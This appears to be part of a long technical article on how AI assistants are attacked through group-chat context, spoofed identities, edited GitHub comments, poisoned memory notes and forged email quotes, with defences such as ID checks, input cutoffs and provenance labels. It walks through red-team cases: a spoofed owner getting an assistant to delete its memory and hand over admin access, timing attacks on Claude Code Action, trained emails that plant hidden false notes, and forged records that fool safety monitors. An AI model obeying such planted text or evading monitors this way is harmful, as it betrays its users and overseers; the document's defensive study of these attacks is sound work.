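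VulnCheck also classifies the flaw as a "confused deputy", a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. That description captures the danger better than either score. The damage depends on which tools the assistant has and on whether the model acts on what it reads. None of the project's three advisories reports a real attack or measures how often a model would act on an outsider's message.

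Shortly after these fixes, OpenClaw introduced the `contextVisibility` setting in version 2026.4.5. Its default is `all`, so if the program works as documented, a default installation should again show the model the kind of messages the fixes had removed. The project now classes reports that show only this as "hardening findings", meaning possible improvements rather than breaches. For a finding to count as a breach, the report must show that an attacker got past a boundary such as a login, a tool restriction or an approval step.

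There is a reasonable case for this position. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each installation has one trusted operator, and an assistant that reads email and web pages takes in strangers' text all day. Filtering the group chat wouldn't change that. But someone who sets up an allowlist could easily believe it keeps unlisted people from influencing the assistant. By default it only keeps them from starting a task, and the word "allowlist" doesn't make that clear.

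Text could also bypass the sender check through routes other than thread history. GitLab's *GHSA-rm2p-j3r7-4x4j* (2026) describes a flaw that let Slack reactions and pinned messages enter the context even when the sender rules should have kept them out. In another flaw, described in GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026), a workspace member without permission could add text to an active session through Slack's buttons and forms. A programmer can forget the check in any feature that supplies text to the model, so a single check at the point where all text enters the context would be more reliable than a separate one for each feature.

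### The right name on the wrong account

All of these checks work only if the program identifies the sender correctly. On a chat platform, people see a display name, which its owner can usually change. The platform also gives each account a permanent ID that the owner can't change. A program that checks the display name instead of the ID will accept anyone who copies the name.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers had two weeks to try to break a group of assistants running on OpenClaw. One researcher repeatedly asked an assistant named Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account ID had not changed and refused again.

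The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there. It judged the sender mainly by name and tone, and accepted the researcher as its owner. The researcher got Ash to delete the files holding its memory, tool settings and records of people, change its own name, and hand over administrative access.

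In the first channel, Ash caught the impostor by noticing that one account had used two names, so it didn't need to know which account belonged to Chris. In the new channel it had seen only one name, so it would have needed Chris's ID for comparison. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the assistant's standing instructions, where it is available in every channel. Having ordinary code compare the IDs before the model reads the message would be safer still, since a model might skip the comparison or accept a persuasive sender's explanation for a mismatch.

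This was a single demonstration on an assistant with no restrictions on its tools, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The assistant ran on Kimi K2.5. A newer model might ask for proof, but it still couldn't recognise Chris's account without something to compare it with.

Programs can make the same mistake before a model is involved. GitHub's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), the project's advisory on Slack names, reports that OpenClaw's allowlist could match a display name, so someone who changed theirs could gain access meant for another person. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) records the equivalent flaw on Discord. Both flaws have a severity score of 8.6, compared with 2.3 for the Teams history flaw. The gap makes sense because someone who passes as a permitted sender can give the assistant orders directly, while an outsider whose message is only in the history depends on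 the model acting on it.

These were two of several similar flaws. The security engineer Philip Garabandic found five with an AI tool that searched the code for repeats of OpenClaw's past mistakes, according to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026). The project had already fixed the problem on Telegram, but not on other platforms.

Permanent IDs are not enough if the program looks them up by name. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains that some of the platform connections looked up allowlisted names at startup and stored the matching IDs. An attacker who took a permitted person's name before a restart could have their own ID stored instead. Every later check would compare IDs correctly and let the attacker in.

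The fixes require matching by ID. On Telegram, OpenClaw's sender allowlists now accept only numeric IDs, and a username in the list produces a warning and matches nobody. On several other platforms, owners who want to match by name must turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. OpenClaw's guide to groups still lists display names as one way to identify a sender when granting tools to particular people, so owners should use the ID there too.

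### Why an ID stops at the edge of its platform

A permanent ID identifies someone only on the platform that issued it. A program can't tell from Ines's Slack ID which Discord account is hers, and on WhatsApp or Signal OpenClaw identifies her by her phone number. If a message arrives from "Ines" on a platform where the assistant has never dealt with her, the assistant is in the same position as Ash in the new channel. Shapira and colleagues warn that some environments may not offer a stable, verifiable ID at all.

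Somebody therefore has to link the accounts. OpenClaw lets the owner record that accounts on different platforms belong to the same person, so that their private conversations share one session. The link is only as reliable as the owner's reason for making it. By default, when an unknown sender sends a direct message, OpenClaw issues a code that expires after an hour and ignores the sender until the owner approves the code. If Ines reads the code to the owner over the phone or in person, the owner has good evidence that the new account is hers. But if the owner approves the code because the account is called "Ines", the code provides no extra evidence that the account is hers.

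Even a correct link identifies an account, not the person using it. Someone who has broken into Ines's Slack account can send messages under her ID as well as her name.

### What the assistant misses without the outsiders

Filtering can remove useful context because people often explain themselves across several messages. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives an example from Claude Tag, which puts the Claude assistant in a Slack channel. One engineer has a theory about a bug and another has the evidence for it, but neither asks for help. An earlier version judged each message separately and did nothing, while the newer version reads them together and starts investigating.

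Anthropic reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to speak up or stay silent. This is only indirect evidence about filtering, because the update also gave Claude its memory and standing instructions for this decision, Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, and choosing when to speak is different from understanding an approval. But the example shows how a filter could remove useful information. If only one of the engineers were on an allowlist, the assistant would see the theory or the evidence, but not both.

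Trigger authorisation is also harder to apply when an assistant starts work unprompted. Neither engineer gave the assistant a task, so there is no single request whose sender a program can check. Anyone whose messages the assistant reads may be able to make it start work, within the permissions its owner has given it.

A program that filters messages can preserve some context by leaving a marker where it removed one. In the `allowlist` version of Ines's thread, a marker would show that she had replied to a removed message, so the assistant could ask her what "this" meant instead of guessing. The marker should come from the program and contain none of the outsider's text, not even the display name, since an attacker can write a claim there too.

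The owner can also keep the whole thread and limit what the assistant can do in that group. OpenClaw lets its owner turn off particular tools for everyone in a group, then restore them for chosen senders. Restoring them for Ines would bring back the original problem, because her request would run with her permissions while Piet's message was still in the context. Leaving payment tools off for everyone is safer in a group that includes outsiders. The assistant can still read Lena's request and explain it to Ines, who can change the bank details somewhere that Lena and Piet can't post.

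## Messages edited or added after a task was authorised

An assistant often reads a thread some time after a person has authorised it to act, and the thread can change in between. In the group chat above, Ines replies to Lena's request for a new bank account and asks the assistant to deal with it. The program checks that Ines is a permitted sender and accepts the task. If Lena edits her message before the assistant loads the thread, Ines appears to have passed on an account number she never saw, even though the program identified everyone correctly.

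Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed. The gap between check and use may last only a second or two in a chat, but it can be longer on GitHub, where a request often starts a job that has to queue and start up before the assistant reads anything.

### The input cutoff in Claude Code Action

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's programming assistant inside a GitHub project. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, when someone mentions Claude in a comment on an issue or a pull request (a proposed code change), it can analyze code, make changes and push them to the project. Owners can also set it to start when someone applies a particular label to an issue. By default, only people with write access (permission to change the project's code) can trigger it, according to Anthropic's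 *Security*.

That rule controls who starts a task, but on a public project anyone can comment on the issue the assistant is about to read. The action therefore has an input cutoff, a time after which new or edited messages stay out of a task that someone has already authorised. If T is the time of the trigger, the assistant should receive a comment c only if

created(c) ≤ T and last edited(c) ≤ T

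According to the commit message (the programmer's note on a change) in Anthropic's *Claude Code Action*, without the second condition an attacker could post a harmless comment, wait for someone to trigger Claude, and then edit the comment. To apply the rule, the action retrieves from GitHub the times when each comment was last updated and last edited.

The action omits any comment that fails the test instead of restoring its earlier wording, so fixing a typo a moment too late removes the whole comment from the assistant's view. An attacker who can edit other people's comments could presumably use this to hide a maintainer's objection.

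The cutoff also does not exclude comments that outsiders posted before the task began. It is still useful in a narrower way, because the person who started the task had a chance to read everything the assistant will read.

### An issue edited before the assistant read it

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an attack that exploited this gap through the text of an issue. The attacker first needed permission to edit other people's issues, which an ordinary visitor doesn't have. They could get it through Anthropic's example configuration for sorting new issues, which let anyone trigger the assistant. The assistant held an access token for editing issues and by default posted a public summary of its work. An attacker could trick it into including the token in that summary.

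The attacker then waited for a trusted person to open an issue that mentioned Claude, and edited the issue before the job fetched it. The permission check passed because a trusted person had created the issue. The assistant read the attacker's text as the trusted person's request, and could leak credentials that gave write access to the project.

A late edit like this is more dangerous than a late comment because the attacker's words appeared under the name of someone the assistant was supposed to obey. A comment would have carried the attacker's own name.

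Anthropic's fix was to ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. The Hacker News reports that version 1.0.94 includes the fixes for RyotaK's findings, which Anthropic rated together at 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale. RyotaK tested the attack on Anthropic's own code only in private copies. The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used it in a real attack, though attackers had exploited related configuration mistakes elsewhere.

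The message for the commit that introduced the cutoff mentions comments and reviews but not the text of the issue itself, which this attacker changed. A cutoff has to cover all text that can reach the model, including anything the assistant fetches. In the issue-sorting configuration, for example, Claude uses a tool to retrieve the issue after starting work, so a program that applies the cutoff only when it prepares the first prompt would miss whatever that tool returns.

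### A cutoff taken from the wrong event

In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt AI reported a way to move the cutoff. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* traces the flaw in version 1.0.185 to two decisions that relied on different events.

When a maintainer applies the trigger label, GitHub sends the action a webhook, an automatic notice of what happened and who did it. The action checked that person's permission correctly, but it also needed the time of the event for its cutoff. For labels, it took this time from the issue's history rather than the webhook. It used the most recent time anyone had applied a label of that name, without checking who had applied it.

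The attacker in this case is a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can comment and manage labels but can't change code or start the action. CodeAnt's test used the following timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The issue already contains the maintainer's task, which is to copy the latest release approval value into a file and push it to the project |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applies the trigger label, and the permission check passes |
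| 10:02 | The triage collaborator posts a comment with a release approval value of their own |
| 10:03 | The collaborator removes the label and applies it again |

The collaborator's own attempt to start the action fails because they don't have write access, but applying the label still adds an entry to the issue's history. The maintainer's job, which is still starting up, reads that entry and uses 10:03 as its own start time, so it accepts the 10:02 comment as one that was already there.

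The comment contained only a value, not an instruction, so a detector that looks for commands would have found nothing. GitHub's record was also accurate throughout. The program had misidentified the event that started the assistant's task, so the assistant acted on an approval that nobody with authority had given.

CodeAnt compared the attack with four control cases.

| Case | Cutoff used | Did the model get the comment? | Result |
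|---|---|---|---|
| Only the collaborator applies the label | None, because the action refuses to run | No | Nothing written |
| Only the maintainer applies the label | 10:01 | No | No file |
| The collaborator later applies a different label | 10:01 | No | No file |
| The collaborator later reapplies the same label | 10:03 | Yes | File written and pushed |
| The same, but the program must match the person who applied the label | 10:01 | No | No file |

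The controls isolate the cause well, since the attack fails if the later label has a different name or if the program checks who applied it. CodeAnt ran the attack and the matching controls three times with the same results, which is enough for deterministic code.

The evidence about the model is weaker. CodeAnt used the action's real code for choosing the cutoff and building the prompt, and Claude Code's real tools for writing and pushing the file. But Jha describes a "loopback-only model fixture", which suggests that a script on the test machine stood in for the model. The test therefore shows that the value reaches the prompt and that the tools will push it, but it doesn't measure how often Claude would use the value. Claude would have little reason to refuse, though, since the maintainer had asked for the latest value.

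### Who could exploit it, and whether Anthropic has fixed it

Anthropic confirmed the flaw on August 13 and rated it High, with a CVSS score of 7.5. Several conditions kept it from being rated Critical. The project had to use a label to start Claude and give Claude write access. The attacker had to be a collaborator with at least permission to manage labels, and had to act before the job looked up the issue's history. A comment also had to be able to change the outcome of the maintainer's task. Jha does not claim that every value inserted this way would let an attacker run code.

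Another limit is that, according to Anthropic, the action by default has Claude put its changes on a new branch, a separate line of work within the project, and leaves a person to open the pull request. A reviewer could therefore notice a wrong approval file before it entered the main code. However, software that automatically builds or releases from new branches would run before any such review.

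As of August 24, 2026, Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version. CodeAnt's second account of the flaw, Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, cites pull request 1592, a proposed change to how the action works out trigger times, but does not identify it as the fix. Projects that start Claude with a label should check the release notes for an explicit fix before relying on the cutoff.

Until then, CodeAnt recommends letting only people with write access apply the trigger label, and having someone review the results before other software uses them. Anthropic also offers an optional list of people whose comments Claude may read. If the triage collaborator was not on it, the list should have kept the comment out even with the wrong cutoff. It would also have kept out useful comments from anyone else not on the list.

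### One event for both decisions

One event must therefore determine both who authorised a task and which messages the assistant may read. "The newest use of this label" doesn't identify one fixed event, because anyone who can manage labels can apply the label again.

The simplest way to follow the rule is to carry the original event's identifier and time through the whole task. If the platform's notice doesn't include them, the program has to search the history, and Sood lists several conditions for doing so safely. The event must come from the person who passed the permission check and must not be later than the moment the job received its notice. If more than one event still fits, the program should stop.

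Matching the person stops the attack in the timeline but doesn't always identify the right event. If the maintainer reapplies the label at 10:05 to start a second task while the first job is still starting, the first job could use 10:05 as its cutoff and read four minutes of comments that it should have left out. The time limit would prevent this, because the first job received its notice at about 10:01.

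Software that builds and releases code had the same problem without any AI. Google Cloud Build could require a maintainer's comment before it ran an outsider's code. Khan's *Who's SHA is it Anyway* describes a gap between this approval check and the running of the code, which Google has since mitigated. The maintainers of Jupyter Notebook, a popular programming tool, tried to close such a gap by comparing the time of an approving comment with the time of the last change to the code. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* reports that this comparison also had a timing flaw.

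GitHub Security Lab describes a third case, a tool that releases code when someone approves it in a comment. The tool's usage examples now identify the code by its commit hash, a value calculated from the contents, so nobody can substitute different code under the same hash. However, the tool looks up the latest hash after the approval, so if an attacker pushes new code before the lookup, the tool will release that code instead of the approved version. The tool also compares the commit's date with the comment's, but the underlying system, Git, takes the commit's date from the author's computer, so the author can backdate it.

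Email has the same weakness. An email cutoff should use the time the user's server received each message, because the sender sets the Date header. Otherwise an attacker could send a message after the trigger and date it an hour earlier.

### When the platform does not show the edit

A cutoff can only exclude edits that the platform reports. Email senders can't normally change a message after delivery, so the main risk there is an additional message. Chat platforms let people edit their messages, but Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams all give programs the time of a message's last edit, much as GitHub does.

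That time shows that the wording has changed but not what it was before. A program that loads a Slack thread gets the current text. Slack can also send a connected program the old and new text whenever a message is edited, but only a program that was already receiving these notifications can keep the old version.

The edit marker can also be missing. In 2025 Check Point Research reported that an attacker could change a Microsoft Teams message without the "edited" label appearing. If the field that programs read was also blank, a cutoff would have let the new text through as if it were the original. Microsoft has since patched the reported flaws.

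### Copying or hashing the thread

A program can avoid relying on edit times by recording the thread when someone authorises the task. One way is to save a snapshot, a full copy of the messages, and have the assistant read only that. Part of this copy may already exist, because the webhook that starts a GitHub task includes the issue's text at that moment. CodeAnt recommends keeping the original webhook data instead of fetching the same details again.

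The other way is to store a hash of each message. For message i, the program keeps

(idᵢ, H(authorᵢ ‖ textᵢ))

with H and ‖ as in the hash chains described earlier. When the assistant later loads the live thread, the program repeats the calculation and accepts only messages whose identifier and hash match the stored pair. A plain list of hashes is enough if the attacker can't reach the program's own storage; otherwise the list needs a signature, as those chains do.

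The methods differ in what they do about each kind of change.

| Change after the task was authorised | Input cutoff | Snapshot | Stored hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a message | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Someone edits a message, and the platform reports it | Drops the whole message | Keeps the original wording | Detects the change but can't restore the wording |
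| Someone edits a message, and the platform does not report it | Accepts the new wording | Keeps the original wording | Detects the change but can't restore the wording |
| Someone deletes a message | Does not notice | Keeps the message | Detects that it is missing |

A snapshot protects best, but the program has to store people's messages, which may be private. Hashes reveal much less and take up little space, although someone who guesses a short message such as "yes" can confirm the guess by hashing it. The program has to make either record promptly, because a record made a minute after the trigger will include whatever an attacker did in that minute. The program therefore still needs a cutoff for that interval.

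All of these methods can also block a message the assistant should see. Suppose Ines asks the assistant at 10:01 to pay an invoice, then at 10:02 tells it to wait. An assistant that ignores everything after 10:01 will pay. For tasks that are hard to undo, the program should therefore check the live thread again just before the final step and treat late messages according to their effect. A late message from Ines can stop the payment, but no late message should change the amount or the account unless she authorises the task again. If other people's late messages could also pause the task, an attacker could delay payments, but a delay is usually much easier to fix than a payment to the wrong account.

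## False messages that survive in summaries and memory

A false claim can outlast the thread it arrived in. After reading a thread, an assistant may summarize it, pass the summary to another agent, or save a note for later sessions. At each step a model rewrites the text in fewer words, and it can drop the words that show where a claim came from, so that "the email says the manager approved" becomes "the manager approved".

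### One claim, four versions

In the bank-details example, a supplier's email contains a forged quote in which the user appears to give the assistant permission to confirm changes. The assistant might believe the quote but confirm nothing that day because the user asked only for a summary. The false permission could still spread as follows.

| Step | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The supplier's message quotes the user as allowing the assistant to confirm changes | Nothing |
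| Summary | The supplier has new bank details, and the user has allowed the assistant to confirm changes | The supplier as the source of the permission |
| Message to a payments agent | The change of bank details is authorised | Who supposedly authorised it |
| Saved note | The assistant may confirm changes to supplier bank details | The date, the email and the supplier concerned |

The first summary omits the source and states the supplier's claim about the user as fact. By the last step, the permission covers every supplier. If another email with new bank details arrives a month later, the assistant will find the permission in its notes, with no sign that an outsider wrote it, even if the original email has been deleted.

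An accurate summary would have kept two facts: the permission came from the supplier's email, and nobody had checked it.

### What a missing label does to a decision

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much the second fact matters to a safety monitor, a model that reads a proposed action and approves or refuses it. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as paying an invoice that has no matching purchase order, and 16 safe ones. Eleven monitors, nine of them open models, judged each action under four conditions:

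- **No claim:** the note doesn't mention authorisation.
- **Marked unverified:** a planning agent asserts that the action is authorised, and a marker shows that nobody has verified this.
- **Marker lost:** the note simply states that the action is authorised.
- **Marked verified:** the note states that the action is authorised and labels this as verified.

The table gives the average approval of the risky actions for seven of the monitors.

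| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Marker lost | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

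Removing the marker raised approval by 38 to 93 percentage points among the first five monitors, which then treated the claim almost exactly like a verified one. The other six, including four not shown, mostly approved the action even with the marker. For Qwen2.5-3B, any mention of authorisation was apparently enough, whatever its status. Most of these models are small or old, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest, showed the largest effect.

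When the marker was lost, the planning agent's name was lost too, so these figures combine the effects of losing the source and losing the verification status. Hu separated the two in a further test on three monitors. When the note attributed the claim to the requester but didn't mention verification, Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% of the risky actions and Qwen2.5-14B approved 87%. An assistant that writes "according to the supplier" may therefore still mislead the next model unless it adds that nobody has checked the claim.

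### How ordinary summaries lose the label

A warning that a claim is unverified can disappear without an attacker removing it. Hu had five models summarize claims marked this way and five compress them into memory notes, and two stronger models judged the results. The unverified status was missing entirely from 10–13% of the summaries and 36–90% of the memory notes. Llama-3.1-8B kept the status in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 45 of its 50 notes, so an assistant that preserves the status when summarizing may still lose it when writing memory notes.

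Hu then ran the steps in sequence. One model summarized the claim, a second compressed the summary into a note, and a monitor judged the action. The three monitors approved 0–5% of risky actions when the marker was intact and 57–81% after the full sequence. With the marker intact, however, they also refused 47–100% of safe actions, while after the full sequence they refused none.

A better summarizer helped little. It kept wording about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. The summaries often presented the authorisation as the main point and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

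### How one email can leave a lasting note

A saved note can do harm long after the email that produced it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced an emailed instruction that an assistant stored in its first session and still received before its twentieth session. The memory system, Letta, had put the instruction in a block that it gives the assistant before every session.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemGhost, a program that writes emails to plant false notes in an assistant's memory. The attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback. To succeed, the email has to make the assistant save a false fact or preference, keep the assistant's visible reply from revealing this, and change what the assistant does in a later session. MemGhost was trained on an imitation assistant, with rewards for emails that produced a convincing note and a reply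 that didn't reveal it.

The researchers tested it on 56 cases it had not trained on, hiding each email among harmless ones on a real mail server. In background mode, the assistant checks the inbox on a schedule, and in foreground mode, it checks when the user asks. They also tried a foreground request in which the user told the assistant to report what it had checked and done.

| | Background | Foreground | Foreground, with report |
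|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4: note saved | 96.4% | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4: full attack | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6: note saved | 73.2% | 51.8% | 33.9% |
| Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6: full attack | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking for a report exposed nearly all the attacks on OpenClaw, but the assistant still saved the false note in about two-thirds of cases. The user would have to read the report and then remove the note. Blunt commands to save something silently never worked on either assistant, so the attacks' success depended on the trained wording.

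The 87.5% comes from a filtered set of cases. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 possible cases, kept the 108 in which a false note placed directly in OpenClaw's memory made GPT-5.4 behave as the attacker wanted, and drew the 56 test cases from those. The result is therefore strong evidence that an email can plant and hide a note, but it overstates how often an arbitrary false note would change behaviour.

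The paper also assumes that the email has reached the inbox, and leaves out spam filters and sender checks. Yechao Zhang later told The Hacker News that the team had sent the emails through ordinary Gmail accounts, and that more than half the cases still ended with a saved note and no explicit notice to the user. Some variants went to spam.

Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which scans incoming text, missed 91.6% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the assistant's whole run, missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude agent. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling sources, asking the user to confirm before saving sensitive notes, and logging changes to memory, but they didn't test these measures.

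OpenClaw replied that its guidance already tells operators to give untrusted email to a separate reader agent, which has no access to memory and passes on only a summary. The paper did not test that arrangement. Using a reader agent should stop an email from directly triggering a change to memory, but Hu's models dropped the unverified status of claims in this kind of handoff, so the main agent could still save the supplier's claim as a fact.

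In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler described how a poisoned memory entry can also spread to other users and to subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task. The interview concerns MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code's memory that has since been fixed.

### Forged records of the assistant's own checks

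An assistant may also save notes about its own work to avoid repeating checks. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues forged such notes in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026). Their attack assumes that the attacker can already write to the memory, for instance through a compromised plugin, which is a much stronger position than being able to send an email.

The attack, FARMA, first adds three entries suggesting that a check is already complete or unnecessary. It then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as established practice. The repetition makes the assistant more likely to retrieve a forged entry, and most of what it retrieves will agree with the forgeries. In the bank-details example, the equivalent would be a series of notes saying that the firm had already confirmed the new account by phone.

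Each test had 50 trials. With each of three models, an assistant importing medical records skipped its checks in every trial. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering assistant and 48% on a shopping assistant. Those two assistants could also see search results or product listings, which they could weigh against the notes.

| Defence | Medical records | Questions | Shopping |
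|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Keyword filter | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| A-MemGuard, which looks for entries that differ from the majority | 100% | 46% | 38% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The researchers' defence, SENTINEL, scores entries for signs of forgery, such as claiming to match more earlier runs than the memory contains. It rejected none of 326 genuine entries. However, the researchers based its list of suspicious phrases on FARMA's templates, and it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the entries. The low success rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

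SENTINEL also checks source labels, but the forged entries passed that check because the attacker labelled them as the assistant's own verified work. A source label is useful only if whoever writes the note can't choose it.

### Labels outside the text

Hu tested several ways to preserve the label within the text. Adding a rule that only verified authorisation counts removed the effect of losing the label in two Qwen models, but increased it in a smaller Qwen model and made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many legitimate requests. Putting the status in a JSON field raised its survival rate from 20–25% to 85–88% when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the summary, but lowered it from 100% to 10% when Llama-3.1-8B did.

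The alternative is for ordinary code to keep the label where no model can rewrite it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, tested a system of this kind called PPMF. It gives each source a level of authority, from unknown and external up to user-confirmed and system. A claim q in a note can have no more authority than its weakest supporting source:

authority(q) ≤ min {authority(o) : o supports q}

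Only a confirmation recorded by the platform can raise a note's authority level, and only for the same user, target and kind of action. Before the assistant uses a tool, the program finds the notes that support the action and compares their authority with the action's risk. External notes are enough for reading, but a payment needs the user's confirmation. The supplier's permission would remain external however many times the assistant summarized it. The assistant could mention the new account but couldn't use that note to confirm it.

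In a test with 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, every attack got through when Llama3-8B wrote the memories and there was no defence. Adding readable source labels to the memories didn't help, and neither did filtering them after summarization, by which point the source information had been lost. Checking each action beforehand without reliable labels stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action. PPMF stopped all the attacks without blocking any legitimate actions.

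That perfect score is partly due to the test setup, because the researchers supplied correct labels and the program enforced them. Their tests with faulty labels are more informative. When 20% of source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

The program also has to track which sources a note came from. A signature can't show this, because a misleading note that the assistant wrote still has a valid signature. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore combines signatures with a record of the earlier entries that influenced each new one. An entry that depends strongly enough on outside text can't justify a sensitive action. In a scripted test without live models, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and the combined system stopped all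 three.

Its weak point is estimating influence. In one test, the estimate was 0.9 after the first rewrite and fell by 30% with each later one, reaching about 0.22 after the fifth. A cutoff of 0.3 would catch a note based directly on the supplier's email but miss one that had been summarized five times.

Even a correct source label doesn't show whom a claim is about. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes assistants that read a true post about another person's preference and save that preference as their user's. Similarly, "the manager has approved this" in a thread with a supplier could refer to the supplier's manager, but an assistant's note could attribute the approval to the user's manager.

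### A way back to the original

A note can also link to the text it came from. TierMem, described in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), keeps the full history in unchangeable pages and gives every summary the identifiers of the pages it is based on. These links are meant to keep summaries faithful to the record, not to stop attackers, and they don't make an assistant reread the original pages.

Before a consequential action, the program could follow the link itself and show the user the original record, as it could with the GitHub comments. In the example, the link from the note about the user's permission would lead to an email from the supplier. PPMF's tests cover checking authority before an action, but not rereading the source.

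## Checking a quoted message against the original

A saved note's source link leads back to the supplier's email, which shows who made the claim but not whether the user wrote the permission the email quotes. To verify that, a program has to look for the user's own message somewhere the supplier can't write to. The security checks that mail services run on incoming email don't do this.

### What the standard email checks prove

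The checks rely on DNS, the public directory in which the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes technical records about it.

SPF lets a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the delivering server's address against that list. The receiving server looks up the domain in the return address given during delivery, which can differ from the domain in the From line. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)*, warns that a malicious sender can pass the check with their own domain while the message displays someone else's. SPF also checks only the server, so it generally can't detect one user of a mail server writing under another user's address.

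With DKIM, the sending organisation digitally signs a message's body and chosen header fields, and the receiving server checks the signature with a key from DNS. By signing, the organisation claims "some responsibility" for the message, as Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy put it in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2011). *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Development, Deployment, and Operations* (Hansen, Siegel and colleagues, 2010) explains that a valid signature shows the signed content did not change between signing and checking, but not that the content is true or even that the From line is correct.

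DMARC connects these results to the From line. A message passes if SPF or DKIM passes for the domain in the From line or, under a looser setting, for another domain of the same organisation. Herr and Levine (2026) write in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised this use of the domain. Their standard, which replaced the previous DMARC standard in May 2026, does not cover lookalike domains, misleading display names or the content of the message. They add that legitimate messages can fail.

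Forwarding is a common reason for such failures. A mailing list that adds a footer changes the signed body, and its server isn't on the original domain's list of authorized servers. In the ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) experiment, each intermediary recorded the results it saw before changing the message, and signed the record. A valid chain shows that someone changed the message, but not what they changed. Adams and Levine (2026) report in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that receivers also lacked a good way to decide which intermediaries to believe, and mostly relied on lists of trusted ones. They recommend that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets email standards, retire ARC.

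The supplier's email in the bank-details example can pass all of these checks because it comes from a listed server, has the supplier's signature, and shows the supplier's domain in the From line. The forged permission is part of the signed body, so DKIM protects it against later changes along with the rest. The checks cover the message that arrived and the domains that handled it, but none of them compares a quoted copy with the original.

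A pass is still useful, because it shows which organisation is answerable for the whole email, including the quotes. Mail servers usually write their results into a header field called Authentication-Results, but Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, warn that anyone can add or remove unsigned fields like this one without detection. An assistant should therefore accept only results that the user's own mail server produced, not any that arrived with the message.

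### What DKIM2 would add

DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, was still a draft in an IETF working group as of November 1, 2026. Under it, every system that forwards a message would add a signature, and a system that changes the message would also record how to undo the change.

Suppose a mailing list adds a two-line footer to a 12-line email. The recipe for restoring the original would be to copy lines 1 to 12. If the list also replaced line 5, the recipe would be to copy lines 1 to 4, insert the old line 5, and copy lines 6 to 12. The receiving server follows the recipe, hashes the result, and compares that hash with the one the original sender signed. Unlike ARC, this method also shows what the list changed.

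DKIM2 could therefore expose an intermediary that replaced an account number in transit, but not the supplier's forged quote, because the supplier writes the quote before anyone signs the message. A manual reply or forward is a new message, and its first signature covers whatever quoted text it contains. DKIM2 treats the body as a plain string of bytes, so it does not check quotes separately.

The proposal would also make stored originals better evidence. A DKIM2 signature covers nearly all the header fields and records the time of signing and the addresses each system sent the message to. An intact chain on a stored message would be good evidence that a particular domain sent this text to this user at about that time.

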